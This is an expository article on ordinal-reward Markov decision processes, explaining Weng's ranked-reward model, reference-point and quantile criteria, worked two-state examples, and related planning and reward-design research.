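# Ordinal-reward Markov decision processes: planning without numeric rewards

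## Markov decision processes and why the size of a reward matters

An ordinal-reward Markov decision process is a planning model in which a designer ranks the possible rewards from best to worst but doesn't assign them numbers. The computer scientist Paul Weng proposed it in 2011 as a variant of the Markov decision process (MDP), a general model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In an ordinary MDP, every reward is a number. Two designers who rank the rewards identically can still get different plans if they choose different numbers.

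An MDP consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a table of transition probabilities and a reward function. At each step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a. It receives the reward R(s, a) and moves to a next state s′ with the known probability P(s, a, s′). A policy is a rule that fixes which action to take in each state. Following a policy produces a history, meaning a sequence of states and actions, and the usual way to value a history is to add up its rewards after shrinking each one for delay:

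R(s0, a1) + β R(s1, a2) + β² R(s2, a3) + ...

The discount factor β is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. At β = 0.5 a reward one step away has half the weight of an immediate one, and a reward two steps away has a quarter. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the process never stops. Because transitions are random, one policy can produce many different histories, so planners score a policy π by its expected discounted value v(s), the average over the histories that can follow from the starting state s. This value satisfies a recursion, with the sum running over the possible next states:

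v(s) = R(s, π(s)) + β Σ P(s, π(s), s′) v(s′)

An optimal policy has the highest value from every starting state. In the standard model, such a policy always exists, and it needs neither memory nor randomness.

### Why the numbers are hard to choose

A reward function and a discount factor together rank every possible course of events, including uncertain ones. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a self-driving car. A safe trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A drive with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash then has an expected value of 4, so driving is better than staying parked. If a crash is worth −100 instead, the same drive has an expected value of −1, so the car should stay parked. The best choice changes even though a safe trip is still better than parking and parking is still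 better than crashing.

A designer can estimate transition probabilities by experiment, but no comparable experiment can determine what reward to assign to a crash. *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* (Weng, 2011) starts from this difference and considers two situations. In the first, numeric rewards make sense in principle, but the designer has no good grounds for preferring one value to another. In the second, the rewards are qualitative to begin with. For example, a robot crossing hostile ground might pass through zones that its operators can label only as safe, mildly dangerous, dangerous or very dangerous, and it is not clear what adding up such labels would mean.

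Two years earlier, in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier had given three reasons why people find rewards hard to specify. They struggle to turn preferences into precise numbers, they must do so for every state and action, and they easily confuse a state's immediate reward with its long-term value, calling a state good because it leads to other good states. A ranking helps with the first problem, but the designer must still place every state and action on the ranked scale and can still place a state too high because of where it leads.

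Muslimani and colleagues describe reward design by human engineers as difficult and error-prone, and newer systems that give the job to language models still work by trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of such systems, found diminishing returns from repeated revision. Its likely explanation is that most of the reward functions are weighted sums and later rounds mainly tune the coefficients, which are the kind of information a ranking leaves out.

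### A two-state example

Weng gives an example small enough to solve by hand, with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In state 1, the agent can take action a, which earns a small reward and leaves it in state 1, or action b, which earns a big reward but moves it to state 2 half the time. In state 2, the only available action earns nothing and returns the agent to state 1. There are two policies to compare: policy A, which always takes action a in state 1, and policy B, which always takes action b there.

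Write x for the small reward and y for the big one. Policy A earns x at every step, so its value from state 1 is x + 0.5x + 0.25x + ..., which comes to 2x. For Policy B the recursion gives two equations:

v(1) = y + 0.5 × (0.5 v(1) + 0.5 v(2))

v(2) = 0 + 0.5 v(1)

Substituting the second into the first gives v(1) = y + 0.375 v(1), and hence v(1) = 1.6y.

If the rewards are 2 for big, 1 for small and 0 for nothing, Policy B scores higher, 3.2 to 2. If they are 10, 9 and 0, Policy A scores higher, 18 to 16, even though the ranking of the rewards is the same.

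If the big reward is worth 1, no reward is worth 0 and the small reward is worth x, then Policy A is worth 2x and Policy B is worth 1.6, so A is better exactly when x exceeds 0.8. The small reward is half the big one in the first set of numbers, which is below this threshold, and nine tenths of it in the second, which is above. The threshold depends on the discount factor β. It equals 2/(2 + β), which falls from 1 toward two thirds as the planner gives more weight to the future. When β is near 0, the unpaid step in state 2 hardly matters, so playing safe is better only if the small reward is about as good as the big one.

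### How many numbers a ranking leaves open

Setting the ends of the scale to 1 and 0 was harmless because preferences between policies don't change when every reward is multiplied by the same positive number λ and increased by the same constant c. Weng states this as a lemma in *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes*, a follow-up from 2012. A policy worth v becomes worth λv + c/(1 − β). Multiplying all the values by a positive number keeps them in the same order, and so does adding the same constant to each. Muslimani and colleagues prove a version for arbitrary probability distributions over histories, including ones that no ordinary policy could generate.

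A designer with n reward levels can therefore always set the best to 1 and the worst to 0, which leaves n − 2 values to choose. With two levels, none are left. For example, if one kind of goal earns a reward and everything else earns zero, any positive reward for the goal yields the same optimal policies. With three levels, the designer must still choose the middle value, and in the two-state example that value determines which policy is optimal.

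Adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged only if all histories have the same length. Weng notes that the result fails when the process can enter a final state where no further action takes place. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it finishes a task. Adding 2 to every reward makes this +1 per step, so the agent does best by never finishing.

### Ranked rewards and count vectors

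The ordinal model keeps the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, but its reward function assigns each state and action a level on a ranked scale r1 > r2 > ... > rn, where r1 is the best. Weng also assumes that the designer can identify one neutral level. In the two-state example, r1 is the big reward, r2 is the small one and r3 is nothing, which is the natural neutral level.

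A planner cannot add reward levels, but it can count how often each one occurs in a history, giving an occurrence i steps from the start a weight of βⁱ. A policy's count vector is the average of these weighted counts over the histories the policy can produce, with one entry per level. The ordinary recursion still computes this vector, with vectors in place of numbers. Receiving level r1 adds (1, 0, 0), receiving r2 adds (0, 1, 0), and so on.

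Policy A receives r2 at every step, so its count vector from state 1 is (0, 1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1, 0) + ... = (0, 2, 0). Policy B's count vectors from states 1 and 2, B1 and B2, satisfy B1 = (1, 0, 0) + 0.25 B1 + 0.25 B2 and B2 = (0, 0, 1) + 0.5 B1. Substituting the second equation into the first gives 0.625 B1 = (1, 0, 0.25), so B1 = (1.6, 0, 0.4).

| From state 1 | r1 (big) | r2 (small) | r3 (nothing) | Value with 2, 1, 0 | Value with 10, 9, 0 |
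|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| Policy B | 1.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 16 |

If numeric rewards become available, multiplying each count by its level's reward and adding the results gives the policy's ordinary value. Every step yields exactly one reward, so over an endless process the counts in each vector always total 1/(1 − β), which is 2 here. Dividing by that total turns counts into shares: all of A's rewards are small, while 80% of B's are big and 20% are nothing. The threshold is 0.8 because choosing between the policies amounts to choosing between the small reward for certain and an 80% chance of the big one.

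All of this depends on the assumption, which Weng states explicitly, that two policies with the same expected discounted counts are equally good. Standard MDPs rely on the same assumption, so the ordinal model adds no new restriction here, but it is still a substantial one for a model meant to avoid numbers. At β = 0.5, one big reward now must be exactly as good as two big rewards one step later, and a certain big reward must be exactly as good as a 50% chance of two. The assumption also rules out preferences about patterns of rewards. A robot's operators might consider three dangerous zones in a row worse than three spread over a journey, but the counts reflect that difference only through discounting.

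### What the ranking alone can decide

Some count vectors can be compared using only the ranking of the rewards. A count vector N dominates another, N′, if for every level it has at least as many rewards at that level or better, that is, if N1 + ... + Ni ≥ N′1 + ... + N′i for every i from 1 to n. Statisticians call this condition first-order stochastic dominance.

The running totals are 0, 2 and 2 for Policy A and 1.6, 1.6 and 2 for Policy B. Neither policy dominates, because B has more rewards at the top level but A has more at the small level or better. If state 2 gave the small reward instead of nothing, B's count vector would be (1.6, 0.4, 0), with running totals of 1.6, 2 and 2, and B would dominate A. The designer could then choose B without assigning numeric values to the rewards.

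A and B can't be ranked for the same reason that their order reversed earlier. A policy's value is the sum of its running totals, each multiplied by the gap between that level's value and the next one down, plus a constant that all policies share. In the example the gaps are 1 − x and x, so A's advantage over B is −1.6(1 − x) + 0.4x, or 2x − 1.6. A policy that is higher in every running total never has the lower value, whatever the gaps, but if each policy is higher in some totals, some reward values favor one policy and some favor the other.

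Dominance is therefore safe, but it often can't rank two policies, and Weng expects it to leave too many undominated policies in an MDP to be usable on its own. A lexicographic rule would settle every case by comparing counts of the best level first and moving down only to break ties. It would pick Policy B even if the small reward were almost as large as the big one, and Weng objects that it would prefer a single reward of the best level to a hundred of the second best. He wanted a rule that allows trade-offs between levels, and proposed scoring policies by how often their rewards beat a fixed reference point. *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, a later paper by Weng and Zanuttini, adds a tutor who compares sequences of rewards.

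### Earlier answers

Work on planning without numeric rewards began long before Weng's paper. Mitten (1974), in *Preference Order Dynamic Programming*, replaced the numeric objective of multi-stage planning with preference relations and gave conditions under which solving the problem stage by stage still yields an optimal sequence of decisions. He imagined a computer presenting alternatives at each stage and the decision maker picking the best. Sobel (1975), in *Ordinal Dynamic Programming*, extended the idea to deterministic and random processes that never end, and showed that an optimal policy exists if and only if some stationary policy, one that applies the same rule at every step, is optimal. Both papers assume that the decision maker already has a preference order over general outcomes. Weng assumes only a ranking of single rewards, and then has to construct the preferences between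 policies.

Possibilistic MDPs use ranks in place of numeric probabilities as well as numeric rewards. Sabbadin (1999), in *A Possibilistic Model for Qualitative Sequential Decision Problems under Uncertainty*, grades the plausibility and desirability of outcomes on one finite ranked scale, and replaces sums and products with minima and maxima. A cautious planner judges a policy by its worst sufficiently plausible history, and an adventurous planner judges it by the best. Suppose that both outcomes of action b in the two-state example are fully possible, and that a history is only as good as its worst reward. The cautious planner then picks Policy A, because the agent might land in state 2 under Policy B. The adventurous planner picks Policy B, because the agent might never leave state 1.

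The possibilistic approach loses detail. In *Lexicographic refinements in stationary possibilistic Markov Decision Processes* (2018), Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues describe a "drowning effect", in which one plausible good or bad outcome hides every other difference between policies. In their example, a business owner can save or advertise. Over two steps, advertising guarantees a satisfaction of at least 0.5, while saving might lead to 0.3, yet the adventurous criterion scores both at 0.5. The approach also requires plausibility and desirability to share a scale, and Ben Amor and colleagues point out that simulation can supply estimates of probabilities but not of possibilities. When the probabilities are known, as in Weng's setting, replacing them with possibilities discards good information.

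Regan and Boutilier kept both the probabilities and the numeric rewards, and allowed the rewards to be uncertain. Their planner starts from a set of reward functions that the designer considers feasible. A policy's regret under one of these functions is the gap between its value and that of the best policy for that function, and the planner looks for the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the two-state example, suppose that x could lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Policy A could fall short by as much as 1.6, Policy B by at most 0.4, so of the two the planner prefers B. (A random mixture of them can bring the figure down to 0.32.)

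The planner then narrows the range with yes-or-no questions. It first asks whether the small reward is worth at least 0.5. If the answer is no, it chooses B. If the answer is yes, it asks whether the reward is worth at least 0.75. A no at this point also leads to B, while a yes leaves A with a maximum regret of 0.1, compared with 0.4 for B. Two answers are enough for a good decision, and nobody has to state x. The designer can also answer without thinking in numbers, because each question can be a choice between the small reward for certain and a gamble on the big one.

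The exact method is slow because it repeatedly solves an optimization problem with one integer variable for every state-action pair, although Regan and Boutilier found that a faster approximation came close in practice. Weng notes that finding the best deterministic policy under this kind of worst-case criterion is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large instances efficiently.

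## Comparing policies against a reference point

To replace the lexicographic rule with one that allows trade-offs, Weng listed the properties that a reasonable comparison of count vectors should have and found that the rules satisfying them are weighted sums of the counts, as in an ordinary MDP. He interprets the weights in a new way, taking them from the rewards that some other plan or policy collects.

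### The axioms

Write N ≿ N′ when count vector N is at least as good as N′, N ≻ N′ when it is strictly better and N ~ N′ when the two are equally good. Let ei be the vector that contains one reward of level ri and nothing else. The axioms are:

- **A1.** Any two vectors can be compared, and the comparisons are transitive: if N ≿ N′ and N′ ≿ N″, then N ≿ N″.
- **A2.** Adding the same reward to both sides changes nothing: N ≿ N′ exactly when N + ei ≿ N′ + ei, for every level i.
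- **A3.** If N ≻ N′, then for any vectors M and M′ there is a whole number m such that mN + M ≿ mN′ + M′. In other words, any advantage, repeated often enough, makes up for any disadvantage.
- **A4.** Single rewards follow the designer's ranking: e1 ≿ e2 ≿ ... ≿ en.
- **A5.** Adding a reward of the neutral level rk makes no difference: N ~ N + ek.

Weng's theorem is that A1 to A3 hold exactly when there are numbers u(r1), ..., u(rn) such that

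N ≿ N′ exactly when N1 u(r1) + ... + Nn u(rn) ≥ N′1 u(r1) + ... + N′n u(rn).

A designer who accepts the first three axioms is therefore committed to numeric rewards, whether or not she can say what they are.

As written, A2 is slightly too weak for this result. Suppose a rule ranks vectors by their total count, rounded down to a whole number. Adding one reward to both sides raises both totals by exactly 1, so A2 holds, and so do A1 and A3. But the rule ranks half a big reward equal to no reward, and a whole big reward higher. A weighted sum can't do this, because if half a big reward adds nothing to the sum, neither does a whole one. Whole-number counts would avoid the problem, but discounted counts are usually fractions. Weng's proof relies on a stronger condition, given in a footnote, that adding any vector to both sides must not change the ranking. For fractional counts, multiplying both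 vectors by the same positive number must also leave the ranking unchanged, which he assumes explicitly in his 2012 paper.

The theorem also takes the discounted counts as given. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) instead starts from preferences over lotteries (probability distributions) whose outcomes are whole courses of events. Its independence and continuity axioms correspond to A2 and A3. If past events also never affect preferences about the future, each transition gets a reward and a multiplier that scales everything after it. A plain sum of rewards requires a further axiom.

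### Should every reward have a price?

A3 rules out lexicographic comparison, in which one big reward beats any number of small ones. Under that kind of comparison, the advantage of a small reward over nothing can never grow large enough to offset a big reward. Weng finds A3 natural, but some people who work on safety reject it, usually because they want no quantity of ordinary rewards to make up for a disaster.

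In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) use a "Safety First" axiom, which says that a lottery with any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every lottery without one. Representing such preferences requires two numbers per outcome: an unsafe outcome gets (−1, 0) and a safe one gets (0, u). The planner compares expected totals on the first number and uses the second only to break ties. The first total is the probability of staying safe, minus 1. In their example, an agent chooses a safer route over a richer one, but takes the richer route when both are equally safe.

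Like ordinary MDPs, such lexicographic MDPs have a policy without memory or randomness that is optimal from every starting state, as long as every level of priority is discounted. This isn't true of constrained MDPs, the more common approach, in which the planner maximizes one quantity while keeping another within a limit.

Related proposals apply strict priority to AI systems. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that an instruction to shut down should outrank every other task. *LexiSafe* (2026) puts safety ahead of reward when learning from a fixed set of data.

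Strict priority is very demanding, though. The self-driving car from the earlier example would have to stay parked if driving carried any chance of a crash, since parking carries none. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that their approach suits only goals that can't be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice. They also note that ordinary rewards may be enough when the environment is known and fixed, as in Weng's setting. A finite MDP has finitely many policies without memory or randomness, so some penalty is large enough to reproduce the lexicographic choice. The size needed depends on the transition probabilities, so a designer can't work it out from the ranking alone.

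### From values to a reference point

A4 and A5 turn the unknown values into something that a designer might observe. Suppose first that the neutral level is the lowest, so that u(rn) = 0. By A4, the gap between each level's value and the next one down is never negative. A list of non-negative numbers, one per level, can be read as a count vector. Weng calls this vector the reference point, written Ñ. Each level's value is the sum of the gaps below it, so with three levels the weighted sum becomes

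φ(N) = N1 (Ñ1 + Ñ2) + N2 Ñ2.

With more levels, the same rule multiplies each count by the number of reference rewards at that level or worse, excluding neutral ones.

φ counts the pairs of one reward from N and one from Ñ in which the reward from N is at least as good, again leaving out neutral rewards in the reference. Divided by the total number of pairs, this count is the probability that a reward drawn at random from the policy is at least as good as one drawn independently from the reference. The omitted neutral rewards would add the same amount to every policy's probability, so leaving them out doesn't affect the ranking. An optimal policy maximizes this probability.

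If the neutral level is the highest, the value of every other level is minus the number of non-neutral reference rewards at that level or better. Maximizing the score then means maximizing the chance of a reward strictly better than the reference reward. The position of the neutral level therefore determines whether ties count as wins. They do when the neutral level is lowest, but not when it is highest. When it is in the middle, ties count as wins at levels above it but not at levels below it.

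The reference point assigns a number to every level. Once the planner replaces each level in the reward function with its number, any standard MDP solver can solve the problem.

### Choosing the reference

Weng suggests four kinds of reference, the simplest of which is a single reward level. If ties count as wins, the planner then maximizes the number of rewards at that level or better and ignores all other distinctions. In the two-state example, Policy A ranks higher when the reference is the small reward, because big and small rewards then count equally, but Policy B ranks higher when it is the big reward, because small rewards then count for nothing. Weng notes that a single level often makes too few distinctions.

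A designer can also specify a distribution over levels, such as 10% big, 60% small and 30% nothing, and look for the policy most likely to beat a draw from it. This allows any trade-off, but the designer has to supply numbers again.

The reference can instead be a history. In Weng's example of the robot crossing hostile ground, the designer may be able to point to an acceptable path and count the risk levels along it. Suppose the path passes through seven safe zones, two mildly dangerous zones, one dangerous zone and no very dangerous zones. "Safe" is the natural neutral level. Without discounting, the four levels get the values 0, −2, −3 and −3, so a very dangerous zone carries no larger penalty than a dangerous one.

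This is a serious flaw in a method meant to keep robots out of danger. It arises because the formula bases the gap between two adjacent values on a count in the reference, and a sensible path contains no very dangerous zones to count. Making "very dangerous" the neutral level would separate all four levels, with values of 10, 3, 1 and 0. But if the run ends at the goal, every extra step then adds a positive or zero reward, so the robot can gain by delaying its arrival. A better remedy is Weng's suggestion of averaging several histories, provided that at least one goes badly.

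Finally, the reference can be a policy, perhaps one already in use that the designer hopes to improve on. Weng's example is a computer-controlled player in a strategy game that must decide the order in which to produce units and buildings. Giving each decision a numeric value is hard, but recordings of a good human player supply a reference policy. The vector recursion described earlier gives a known policy's count vector. With a history or a policy as the reference, the planner must also know the starting state, because the counts depend on it.

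Training methods for language models now use a very similar construction. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use the model before fine-tuning to generate reference answers to each prompt. They then replace the numeric reward of a new answer with the share of reference answers that score no higher, which is Weng's score with a policy as the reference and ties counted as wins. On programming problems, the trained model passed 32.7% of the tests on average, against 30.2% for the best rival method. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, use the same quantity and call it the "win-rate reward". Both papers use this transformation because the transformed rewards have a known distribution, which makes the mathematics easier. The results are evidence that a ranking can be enough to train on, but both methods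 still need numeric scores to produce that ranking.

### How ties decide the two-state example

From state 1, Policy A has the count vector (0, 2, 0) and Policy B has (1.6, 0, 0.4). Either policy can serve as the reference. Ties count as wins if the neutral level is set to "nothing", but not if it is set to "big".

| Reference | Neutral level | Values of big, small, nothing | Score of A | Score of B | Better policy |
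|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | Nothing | 2, 2, 0 | 4 | 3.2 | A |
| Policy B | Nothing | 1.6, 0, 0 | 0 | 2.56 | B |
| Policy A | Big | 0, −2, −2 | −4 | −0.8 | B |
| Policy B | Big | 0, 0, −0.4 | 0 | −0.16 | A |

When ties count as wins, each policy is the best choice if it is also the reference. With A as the reference, A always matches the small reward, whereas B falls short of it 20% of the time. When ties don't count, the best choice is whichever policy is not the reference. With A as the reference, A never beats the small reward, whereas B does so 80% of the time. If the small reward were neutral, using A as the reference would give all three levels the value 0, and every policy would tie.

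These extreme references make the small reward worth the same as either the big one or nothing. A mixed reference puts its value in between. Policy A is better when the small reward is worth more than 0.8, on a scale where nothing is worth 0 and the big reward is worth 1. This happens when the reference contains more than four small rewards for every big one if ties are counted, or more than four nothings for every small reward if they aren't. The choice of neutral level determines which ratio matters, even though a designer might have a view about only the first.

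Even when no level is obviously neutral, the choice of neutral level matters. With the reference held fixed, moving the neutral level changes the gaps between the values, unlike adding a constant to every numeric reward.

### Does the score suit a single run?

Weng suggests that reference points can help even when the numeric rewards are known. An optimal policy has the best average, which matters most to someone who will use it many times. For someone who will run a policy only once or a few times, he proposes using the optimal policy as the reference and looking for the policy most likely to get better rewards than that reference.

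The two-state example is a counterexample. With rewards of 10, 9 and 0, Policy A is optimal and earns a total of 18 every time. If ties count as wins, the planner stays with A, so suppose they don't. The planner then switches to Policy B, which earns 10 instead of 9 in 80% of its discounted steps.

Policy B earns 10 on the first step. If the agent then lands in state 2, the total can't exceed 10 + 0 + 0.25 × 20 = 15. If it stays in state 1, earns another 10 and then lands in state 2, the total can't exceed 17.5. B beats 18 only if the agent stays in state 1 both times, which has a one in four chance and gives a total of at least 18.33. A single run of B therefore has a three in four chance of earning less than A, and B's average is also lower.

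The score compares single rewards drawn from anywhere in the process, but someone who runs the policy once cares about the total. B wins most steps by 1 and loses the others by 9, and a count of wins ignores these margins. This objection wouldn't apply if the rewards were only ranked, because there would be no total to compare, but Weng makes this proposal for known numeric rewards.

The probability that the total reaches a given threshold is a criterion that does fit a single run. *R2L* (2025) maximizes it by adding the amount still needed to the description of the state. In the example, someone who wants to beat 18 should take action b once and then, if the agent stays in state 1, switch to action a. At that point the agent needs more than 16, counted from the new starting point, and action a guarantees 18. This plan beats 18 half the time, twice as often as Policy B. Neither Policy A nor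 Policy B can follow it, because it depends on what has happened so far. The method also needs numeric rewards to add up, which an ordinal-reward MDP doesn't have.

### What ordinary rewards already assume

The construction also works in reverse, since the gaps between any numeric rewards define a reference point. Weng used this in 2012 to reinterpret standard MDPs. If the rewards are evenly spaced, the implicit reference is a uniform distribution over the levels. A designer who picks 2, 1 and 0 because they look neutral is in effect asking for the policy most likely to match or beat a reward drawn at random from the scale. The rewards 10, 9 and 0 have gaps of 1 and 9, which correspond to a reference with nine small rewards for every big one. This is above the ratio of four to one, so these rewards favor Policy A.

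The idea comes from decision theory, where Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility without Utility*, showed that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to maximizing the probability of doing at least as well as an independent random benchmark. A utility function U that rises from 0 at the worst prize to 1 at the best has the same form as a cumulative probability distribution, so U(x) can be read as the probability that the benchmark is no better than x. Averaging U(x) over a lottery's prizes then gives the lottery's probability of matching or beating the benchmark. Comparing a prize with the benchmark requires only their order, so the only numbers needed are probabilities.

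Castagnoli and Li Calzi offer three readings of the benchmark: what a person could expect if she walked away from the decision, a minimum target whose exact level she doesn't know, or what someone in her position could fairly expect. None of these fully convinces them, but they find all three more illuminating than the usual talk of amounts of utility. The benchmark does make risk aversion simple to explain, since a risk-averse person is one who compares her prospects with a pessimistic benchmark in which bad outcomes are the most likely.

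The equivalence requires the benchmark to be independent of the lottery. *Benchmarking real-valued acts* (Castagnoli and LiCalzi, 2006) treats expected utility as a special case of a broader family in which the benchmark and the lottery may be dependent. Weng's score belongs to the special case, so it does not measure whether a policy would have done better than the reference under the same random events.

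Every set of numeric rewards that fits the ranking corresponds to some reference, so choosing a reference leaves as much to decide as choosing the rewards. With n levels, a reference has n − 2 free numbers, the same as the rewards, because neither the count of the neutral level nor the overall scale matters. Weng concedes that his approach moves the difficulty from setting reward values to picking a reference point, and that the right choice may not be obvious in some problems.

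He defends the reference on the grounds that it can be justified and interpreted in a way that an arbitrary number can't. He is partly right, because people can discuss a goal like "do better than the policy we use now" and check it against records, whereas nobody can check whether a small reward is worth 0.7. But showing that a reference is a good standard of performance doesn't show that the trade-offs it implies are right. The robot's designer may be right that the path is acceptable and still get a planner that treats dangerous and very dangerous zones alike. She would notice only by computing the implied values and judging whether they make sense, and the ranking was supposed to make that kind of judgment unnecessary.

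## Comparing policies by quantiles or against each other

Because the right reference point may not be obvious, Weng proposed another criterion in 2012 for which the designer only has to choose one number, a share τ between 0 and 1. The planner orders a policy's rewards from worst to best, weighted by their discounted counts, and finds the level a share τ of the way along, called the τ quantile. The best policy has the highest τ quantile. At τ = 0.5 the planner compares medians, and at τ = 0.05 it compares the highest level that 95% of each policy's rewards match or exceed.

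The mean, median and mode are three common measures of a typical value, and Weng rules out the mean and the mode. The mean requires numbers. The mode, or most frequent value, can contradict dominance. Suppose that one policy's rewards are 60% middling and 40% bad, and another's are 31% good, 30% middling and 39% bad. The second policy dominates, but its most frequent reward is bad, so a planner using the mode would reject it. The median is a quantile, and a dominant policy never has a lower quantile than the policy it dominates, whatever the value of τ.

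### What τ decides

In the two-state example, all of Policy A's rewards from state 1 are small, so its quantile is "small" for every τ. Policy B's rewards are 20% nothing and 80% big, so its quantile is "nothing" when τ is below 0.2 and "big" when τ is above. So A is better when τ is below 0.2, and B is better when τ is above it, including at the median.

The designer therefore chooses τ instead of a reference. When the reference is a single level, the designer sets that level and the planner maximizes the share of rewards that meet it, whereas the quantile criterion has the designer set the share and the planner maximize the level. With three reward levels, either approach requires choosing one number. With ten, a general reference requires eight, while the quantile criterion still requires only τ.

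A quantile, however, ignores everything except the level at one point in the distribution. If the robot's operators use the median, they must prefer a route that is 51% safe and 49% very dangerous to one that is mildly dangerous throughout. Setting τ to 0.05 reverses this choice, but the criterion still ignores how bad the worst few percent are. Weng considers this insensitivity to extremes an advantage because it makes the criterion robust. The criterion also leaves many policies tied, and he suggests breaking ties by maximizing the share of rewards above the best achievable quantile.

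Some designers already have a τ in mind. Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016), in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*, note that Amazon optimizes the 99.9% quantile for its cloud services to satisfy nearly all customers, not just the average one. For a designer without such a standard, choosing between τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.3 is no less arbitrary than choosing between two values of the small reward.

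When τ is exactly 0.2, Policy B's quantile is ambiguous. The lower quantile is the lowest level for which at least a share τ of the rewards are at that level or worse, which here is "nothing". The upper quantile is the highest level for which at least a share 1 − τ are at that level or better, which is "big". The two rarely differ, but when they do, the designer must choose a rule for combining them. A pessimist would use the lower quantile and choose A, and an optimist would use the upper one and choose B.

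### Why the best policy depends on the starting state

Weng proves that, for any fixed starting state, some deterministic, memoryless policy has the highest possible quantile. The proof uses the fact that a mixture of two policies never has a higher quantile than the better of the two. If the mixture has quantile q, the share of its rewards below q is less than τ. That share is an average of the two policies' shares, so at least one policy has a share less than τ, and its quantile is at least q. Every policy has the same count vector as some mixture of deterministic, memoryless policies, so one of those policies does at least as well.

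In an ordinary MDP, a single policy is optimal from every starting state. This is not true of quantiles, as Weng shows with an example. Two policies, P and Q, are available from a state s. An earlier state s0 leads to s half the time and otherwise to a state where the rewards are 40% middle and 60% worst. Leaving aside the reward for the first step, the distributions are:

| | Best | Middle | Worst | Median |
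|---|---|---|---|---|
| P from s | 52% | 0% | 48% | Best |
| Q from s | 0% | 62% | 38% | Middle |
| P from s0 | 26% | 20% | 54% | Worst |
| Q from s0 | 0% | 51% | 49% | Middle |

P is better from s, but Q is better from s0, even though the other branch is the same for both. This violates axiom A2, under which adding the same rewards to both sides doesn't change which is preferred.

The same thing happens in the two-state example. From state 2, Policy A's rewards are 50% small and 50% nothing, while Policy B's are 40% big and 60% nothing. At τ = 0.55, A's quantile is "small" and B's is "nothing", so A is better from state 2, although B is better from state 1. An agent starting in state 2 would plan to take A's safe action in state 1, but would prefer B's gamble once it got there.

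Ordinary dynamic programming can't handle such reversals. It builds longer plans using only the best continuation from each state, but the best longer plan may include a continuation it has discarded. Gilbert and colleagues have the agent commit to the plan that was best at the start, because replanning at every step can produce a course of action that is worse by every standard.

### Finding the best quantile

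With a fixed starting state, the planner can use linear programming, which optimizes a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear constraints. The unknowns x(s, a) are the expected discounted numbers of times the agent takes action a in state s. They can't be negative, and for each state s they must satisfy

Σ x(s, a) − β Σ P(s′, a, s) x(s′, a) = 1 if s is the starting state, otherwise 0,

where the sums run over all actions a and all preceding states s′. In other words, the agent can leave a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there.

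For each reward level, Weng's program minimizes the count of rewards at that level or worse. The planner starts at the lowest level and moves up until the minimum is at least τ/(1 − β), a share τ of all the rewards. The level where it stops is the best achievable lower quantile.

In the two-state example with τ = 0.1, the planner stops when the minimum reaches 0.2. The smallest possible count of "nothing" is 0, from Policy A. The smallest possible count of "small" or "nothing" is 0.4, from Policy B, so the planner stops and the best achievable quantile is "small". The right policy to use is A, the solution one level down, because 20% of Policy B's rewards are "nothing", which makes its own 0.1 quantile "nothing".

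Weng doesn't say which program's solution to keep. Gilbert and colleagues prove that the policy must come from the level just below the best achievable quantile, unless that quantile is the lowest level, in which case any policy will do. Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, prove the corresponding result for rewards in the long run. To avoid checking every level, their planner starts with any policy, finds its quantile and minimizes the share of rewards at that level or worse. If the minimum is below τ, the new policy has a higher quantile and the planner repeats these steps with it. Otherwise the current policy is optimal. In the example, the planner moves from B to A and stops.

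Weng also offers a program that finds the upper quantile in one step. It assigns the levels arbitrary values in the right order, since only the order affects the quantile, and then uses the fact that a quantile minimizes an asymmetrically weighted absolute error. Weng calls the program linear, but one set of constraints multiplies two unknowns: the count of each level and the distance between that level and the quantile. Linear programs can't contain such products, so an ordinary linear-programming solver can't handle it as written.

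### Quantiles of whole histories

A policy with a good median reward may not have a good median total per run. For example, with rewards of 10, 9 and 0, policy B has a better median reward than policy A, 10 versus 9. But A has the better median total, because three-quarters of B's runs earn less than A.

Gilbert and colleagues optimize quantiles of whole histories. Their designer must be able to rank complete histories, which takes much more work than ranking single rewards unless the rewards are numbers that can be added up. To maximize the τ-quantile, the planner guesses a target and finds the policy most likely to exceed it. If the probability of exceeding the target is more than 1 − τ, the planner raises the target; otherwise, it lowers the target. Each guess halves the remaining range, so ten guesses narrow it about a thousandfold. The planner finds the policy for each target by working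 backward from the last step, with the value accumulated so far included in the state.

When a process never ends, there may be no optimal policy that applies the same rule at every step. In the two-state example, taking action b once and action a from then on yields a total of 19 or 14.5 with equal probability. At τ = 0.6, this plan's quantile is 19, compared with 18 for Policy A and at most 17.5 for Policy B. In an example by Gilbert and colleagues, changing rules after one step raises the 0.95 quantile from 1 to 1.9.

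They tested their method on a data center whose controller decides at each step how many servers to run. With 30 servers, the problem has 2,700 states, one for each combination of servers running and jobs to process. They timed the inner planning step for 20, 30 and 40 servers and found it much more manageable than on random MDPs with 250 to 2,250 states. The experiment measured only speed and combined service quality and power use into one numeric cost, so it doesn't show that designers can avoid choosing numbers by using quantiles. On a random MDP with 100 states, they compared the policy with the best average to one that maximized the 0.1 quantile. The policy with the best average had only a small chance of a high total, whereas the quantile policy achieved the highest total it could with 90% probability.

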